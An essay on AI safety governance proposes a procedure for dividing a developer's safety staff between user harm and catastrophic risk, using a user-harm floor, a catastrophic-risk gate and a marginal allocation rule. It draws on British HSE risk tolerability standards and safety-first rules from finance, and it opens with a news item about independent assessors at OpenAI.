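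Outsiders may soon learn more about OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk. On 16 November 2026, the company signed agreements with four independent organisations to assess its safety work from the inside. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months and publish two reports, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI says the first assessments will focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they are unlikely to reveal much about how the company protects users in crisis.

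## A procedure that combines the rules

Developers already mix the rules to some extent. They set conditions for releasing dangerous models and decide most other questions case by case, often after something has gone wrong. A developer could instead combine the rules deliberately, in six steps:

1. List the work that serves both aims, and staff it first where it pays.
2. Set a floor for user harm.
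3. Set a gate for catastrophic risk.
4. Divide the remaining staff by the marginal rule.
5. Repeat the calculation with other values for the disputed inputs.
6. Record the reasons, and set a date for review.

The floor and the gate come before the marginal rule because they should protect people even if the estimates behind that rule are wrong. The invented developer again has 100 safety staff, 100 expected user deaths a year and 900 expected deaths a year from catastrophe. It now has a floor of 15 people for user harm and needs 80 people to meet its gate.

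### Work that serves both aims

In an earlier example, each person on a shared monitoring system prevented 0.6 user deaths and 0.7 expected deaths from catastrophe, while a specialist in either area prevented one death. Ten people on the system therefore prevent as many deaths as six specialists on user harm and seven on catastrophic risk. Since ten people replace 13, the developer should staff the system first. If ten people replaced only four specialists of each kind, the developer would do better with specialists.

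Managers can apply this test without deciding how a user's death compares with a death in a catastrophe. But it assumes the developer needs both kinds of work. If the user team has almost run out of useful things to do, replacing six of its specialists has little value. Relying on one system also means a single fault can expose both users and strangers to harm at once.

The calculations below leave out shared work, so all 100 people work on one problem or the other.

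### Setting the floor and the gate

A developer can define the floor as a number of people or as a standard for its product, such as handling simulated crises at least as well as the previous model. A number is easy to check, but 15 people could spend a year on work that protects nobody. A standard is closer to what the developer owes its users, though someone still has to estimate how many people are needed to meet it. The 15 in the example is such an estimate, and includes the eight people who carry out the developer's legal duties on user harm.

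The gate can be a limit on the estimated risk or a list of safeguards that must work before release. Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe well enough to tell whether a model is just inside a numerical limit, so a list is more practical. But a developer could complete the list and still have a dangerous model, so someone outside the release team should judge whether the safeguards work.

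The developer must also decide whether the gate applies before further training or only before release. A gate on training can delay research as well as sales, but a gate on release comes too late if the danger is theft of the model or loss of control during testing. In the example, the gate applies to release, and 80 people need a year to complete the safeguards.

### Tolerable risk in industry

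Regulators of dangerous industries have combined limits with trade-offs for decades. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions:

- Unacceptable risks are too high whatever the benefits. The operator must reduce them or stop the activity, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
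- Tolerable risks are ones that people will accept for the sake of some benefit, as long as the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. The operator can stop adding precautions when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.
- Broadly acceptable risks are so low that the regulator usually asks for nothing more, unless a further precaution is reasonably practicable.

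HSE argues for using both limits and cost-benefit comparisons. Regulators who rely only on limits tend to plan for unrealistic worst cases and impose excessive costs. Those who only compare costs with benefits would accept any risk if the benefits were large enough.

The upper limit on one person's yearly risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both. In an earlier version of the example, the developer's product posed an average risk of 1 in a million to its 100 million users, but 1 in 1,000 to the 90,000 users in crisis. The latter risk is ten times the upper limit for the public, which supports a floor aimed mainly at users in crisis.

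The same limits would be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The invented catastrophe gives the average person a yearly risk of about 1 in 9 million, well inside the broadly acceptable region, so a developer that used only the limits for individuals would conclude that it needed no gate. But Britain has a separate standard for accidents that kill many people at once. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that an accident with 50 or more deaths is intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000, and that this limit falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. Extending the standard far beyond the industrial accidents it was meant for gives a limit of about 1 in 900 million for 9 million deaths. The invented catastrophe is 90,000 times as likely as that.

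### Dividing the remaining staff

The floor and the gate together account for 95 of the 100 people. The marginal rule assigns the other five by comparing what a sixteenth person would contribute to work on user harm with what an eighty-first would contribute to work on catastrophic risk.

With logarithmic returns, the marginal rule alone would put 10 people on user harm, which is below the floor, and 90 on catastrophic risk. Once 15 people work on user harm, each of the remaining five would prevent more deaths by working on catastrophic risk, so the final split is 15 on user harm and 85 on catastrophic risk.

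If a team of *x* people instead reduces a harm of size *w* to *w*/*x*, the marginal rule alone would put 25 people on user harm and 75 on catastrophic risk, but the gate requires 80 on catastrophic risk. With those 80 assigned and 15 already on user harm, the remaining five do more good on user harm, so the final split is 20 on user harm and 80 on catastrophic risk.

The table repeats the calculation for the other returns and for the case in which work on catastrophic risk is a tenth as effective. Each entry gives the staff on user harm first, then the staff on catastrophic risk.

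| Returns | Marginal rule alone | With floor and gate | Marginal rule alone, catastrophe work a tenth as effective | With floor and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 / 100 | 15 / 85 | 100 / 0 | 20 / 80 |
| Square root | 1 / 99 | 15 / 85 | 55 / 45 | 20 / 80 |
| Logarithmic | 10 / 90 | 15 / 85 | 53 / 47 | 20 / 80 |
| Remaining harm is *w*/*x* | 25 / 75 | 20 / 80 | 51 / 49 | 20 / 80 |

Managers who disagree completely about returns would therefore differ on where to assign only five people. Other disputed inputs also have little effect. With logarithmic returns, counting each user death twice would move three people to user harm, leaving 18 there and 82 on catastrophic risk. Giving future generations full weight would not change the division, because everyone above the floor is already assigned to catastrophic risk.

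HSE recommends finding the uncertainties that matter and concentrating on them. In this example, they are the sizes of the floor and the gate. The estimate of 80 people deserves particular attention because it depends on some of the same facts as the returns. If work on catastrophic risk were a tenth as effective as the developer thought, 80 people could hardly finish the safeguards in a year.

Most British industries have much more room than this. HSE notes that its upper limits "rarely bite", since even in construction the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000. Nearly all of these industries' decisions are therefore about trade-offs within the limits.

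### When the floor and gate need more than 100 people

Suppose that tests show the new model to be more dangerous than expected, so that the gate now takes 95 people instead of 80. With the floor of 15, the developer needs 110 people and has 100. No division meets both conditions, which leaves three options:

- **A larger budget.** The developer hires ten more people or moves them from product development.
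- **A delayed release.** If 95 people would finish the safeguards in a year, 85 would need about six weeks longer, assuming that extra time can make up for fewer people.
- **No release.** The developer keeps the old model in service. It no longer has to meet the gate for the new one, but it still owes its users the floor.

Delay harms users as well as the company. If the new model would prevent five user deaths a year by handling crises better, waiting six weeks would lead to about 0.6 more expected deaths.

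If managers split the shortage equally by taking five people from each side, they would leave 10 people on user harm and 90 on catastrophic risk, too few to meet either the floor or the gate. The shortage shows that the company's safety budget is too small for the release it has planned. It isn't evidence that users need less protection or that the model is safer. If managers have other evidence that the floor or the gate was too high, they should change it openly, through the same process that set it.

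The person who divides the safety staff often has no authority over the total. Similarly, when HSE considers safety investments on the railways, it cannot ask whether the money would do more good in the National Health Service, because that is a question for the government. A safety manager can't take ten engineers from another department, but can tell the board that the planned release needs them. If the manager lowers the floor instead, the board may never learn that it had to decide whether to provide the engineers.

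### Safety-first rules in finance

Investors face a similar problem when they want high returns but cannot afford to be ruined. In 1952, the economist A. D. Roy proposed a safety-first rule. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes it as minimising the probability of disaster while keeping expected wealth at or above the disastrous level. This is close to a strict lexical rule that puts catastrophe first. An investor who followed Roy's rule would prefer a portfolio with a 1% chance of ruin and a 2% return to one with a 1.1% chance of ruin and a 10% return.

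In another version, which is more like the combined procedure, the investor sets the highest chance of ruin they will accept and then chooses, from the portfolios within that limit, the one with the highest expected return. There may be no portfolio within the limit. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) gives an example in which every mix of two assets has at least a 35% chance of ruin, so no mix would meet a limit of 10%.

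Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, adds a rule for such cases. His main example is how much fertiliser rice farmers in the Philippines should use. A farmer first rejects every technique with too high a chance of disaster, such as earning so little that the family must sell its water buffalo and can no longer prepare the land. The farmer then chooses the most profitable of the rest. If none is safe enough, the farmer chooses the least risky.

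That makes sense for a farmer, who has to plant something. It would be a bad rule for choosing among models to release, because a developer doesn't have to release any of them. A company that followed it could release a model that failed the gate, on the grounds that its other new models failed by more.

### Whether the limits are arbitrary

One objection is that a procedure with a floor and a gate has all the faults of threshold rules. For example, setting the floor at 15 people rather than 12 seems arbitrary. Arzac gives a precise version of the objection for investors. An investor with a fixed limit on the chance of ruin would refuse even the smallest increase in that chance, however much expected wealth it brought, which violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory.

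Arzac also offers the best reply, which is to work out the best choice under every possible limit before settling on one. In his example, an investor can expect final wealth of 0.89 by accepting a 35% chance of ruin, 0.97 by accepting 55%, and 1.12 by accepting 75%. Comparing these results shows that 55% is a bad limit, because tossing a coin between the other two portfolios would give the investor the same chance of ruin and expected wealth of about 1.0.

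The developer can do the same with its floor and gate. The table compares the result of applying each limit separately with the result of the marginal rule alone. For logarithmic returns, it assumes that each doubling of a team prevents another 5% of the original harm.

| Limit | Returns | Staff on user harm / catastrophic risk | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 12 | Logarithmic | 12 / 88 | 0.1 |
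| Floor of 15 | Logarithmic | 15 / 85 | 0.8 |
| Floor of 20 | Logarithmic | 20 / 80 | 2.6 |
| Floor of 30 | Logarithmic | 30 / 70 | 8.4 |
| Gate that needs 80 | Remaining harm is *w*/*x* | 20 / 80 | 0.3 |
| Gate that needs 90 | Remaining harm is *w*/*x* | 10 / 90 | 4.0 |

The choice between 12 and 15 matters little, because both are close to the marginal rule's division. A floor of 30 needs a much stronger defence. Managers can also work out what weight each limit implies. With logarithmic returns, a floor of 15 makes sense only if a user's death counts for about 1.6 times as much as a death in the catastrophe, or if the managers distrust their estimates. For a floor of 30, the ratio is nearly four.

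Managers have good reason to keep the limits even if they can calculate these weights and could in principle use them in the marginal rule instead. The estimates behind that rule are weak, and the people who make them may be under pressure to approve a release. A limit they chose months earlier is easier to check and harder to argue away, even if several different numbers would have been reasonable.

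People can also argue sensibly about which number to choose. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), revised in 1992, set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 because hardly any large group of workers accepted a higher risk. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, at about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The head of an inquiry into a proposed power station at Hinkley Point wanted 1 in 100,000. HSE kept its limit for industry in general but adopted the stricter figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because those stations could broadly meet it.

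HSE published its reasoning partly so that the public could comment, because it believed that experts alone should not decide which risks are tolerable. A developer can ask its users about the floor, but it has no good way to consult everyone a catastrophe might kill. This is a reason for governments to set the gate, or at least approve it.

### Records, reviews and signs of failure

For each number, the developer should record who chose it, why, what it covers, and what evidence would change it. It should also set a review date in advance, so that managers don't reopen the decision only when it becomes inconvenient.

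Events can also justify an early review. The World Internet Conference recommends reassessing a risk when use of a system expands substantially, when the system enters high-impact settings, or when similar incidents cluster. HSE reviews whether a measure had the intended effect and whether better information would have led to a better decision.

These records can show when the procedure is going wrong. If managers relax the gate whenever it would delay a release, the changes will be dated just before planned launches. A gate that never delays anything is weaker evidence of a problem, since the developer may have finished its safeguards early. To discourage last-minute changes, the developer can apply any relaxation only to models after the next one.

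The floor may grow with every scandal. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing commercial adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low. HSE attributes this to the very high standard of care society expects of such businesses. A developer may also have good reasons to respond to a public outcry. But if it adds three people to the floor after each scandal and never removes any, the floor reaches 21 after the second, and the floor and gate together need more than 100 staff.

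Managers may also count the same work twice. Suppose ten people run the common monitoring system. If a manager counts all ten towards both the floor and the gate, the developer seems to need only 85 people and to have 15 to spare. But the ten do the work of only six specialists on user harm and seven on catastrophic risk, so the developer needs 92 people and has eight to spare. Managers can spot this mistake when the two teams' reported staff add up to more than the company employs.

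If a developer is directing effort to whatever it can measure, every project it approves will have a quarterly figure, and at each review it will postpone the projects that lack one. HSE warns against treating a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk.

A subtler mistake is to divide the remaining staff without counting the people already assigned to the floor and the gate. Suppose the gate needs only 40 people, which leaves 45 after the floor. With logarithmic returns, a manager might divide those 45 in the usual proportions of 10% and 90%, which would put about 19 or 20 people in total on user harm. But the floor already gives user harm more than a tenth of the whole staff, so all 45 should work on catastrophic risk. A manager who divides the remainder in the same proportions whatever the floor and gate is probably making this mistake.

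Limits can also lose their meaning as staff change. Stanley and colleagues, who are safety consultants, find that companies often justify their risk limits poorly and misapply them. They stress that companies need to convert a limit on the total risk from all hazards before applying it to a single accident. If a developer's gate allows a total yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and ten teams each apply that figure to a different kind of attack, the total could reach almost 1 in 10,000 even though every team reports that it is within the limit.
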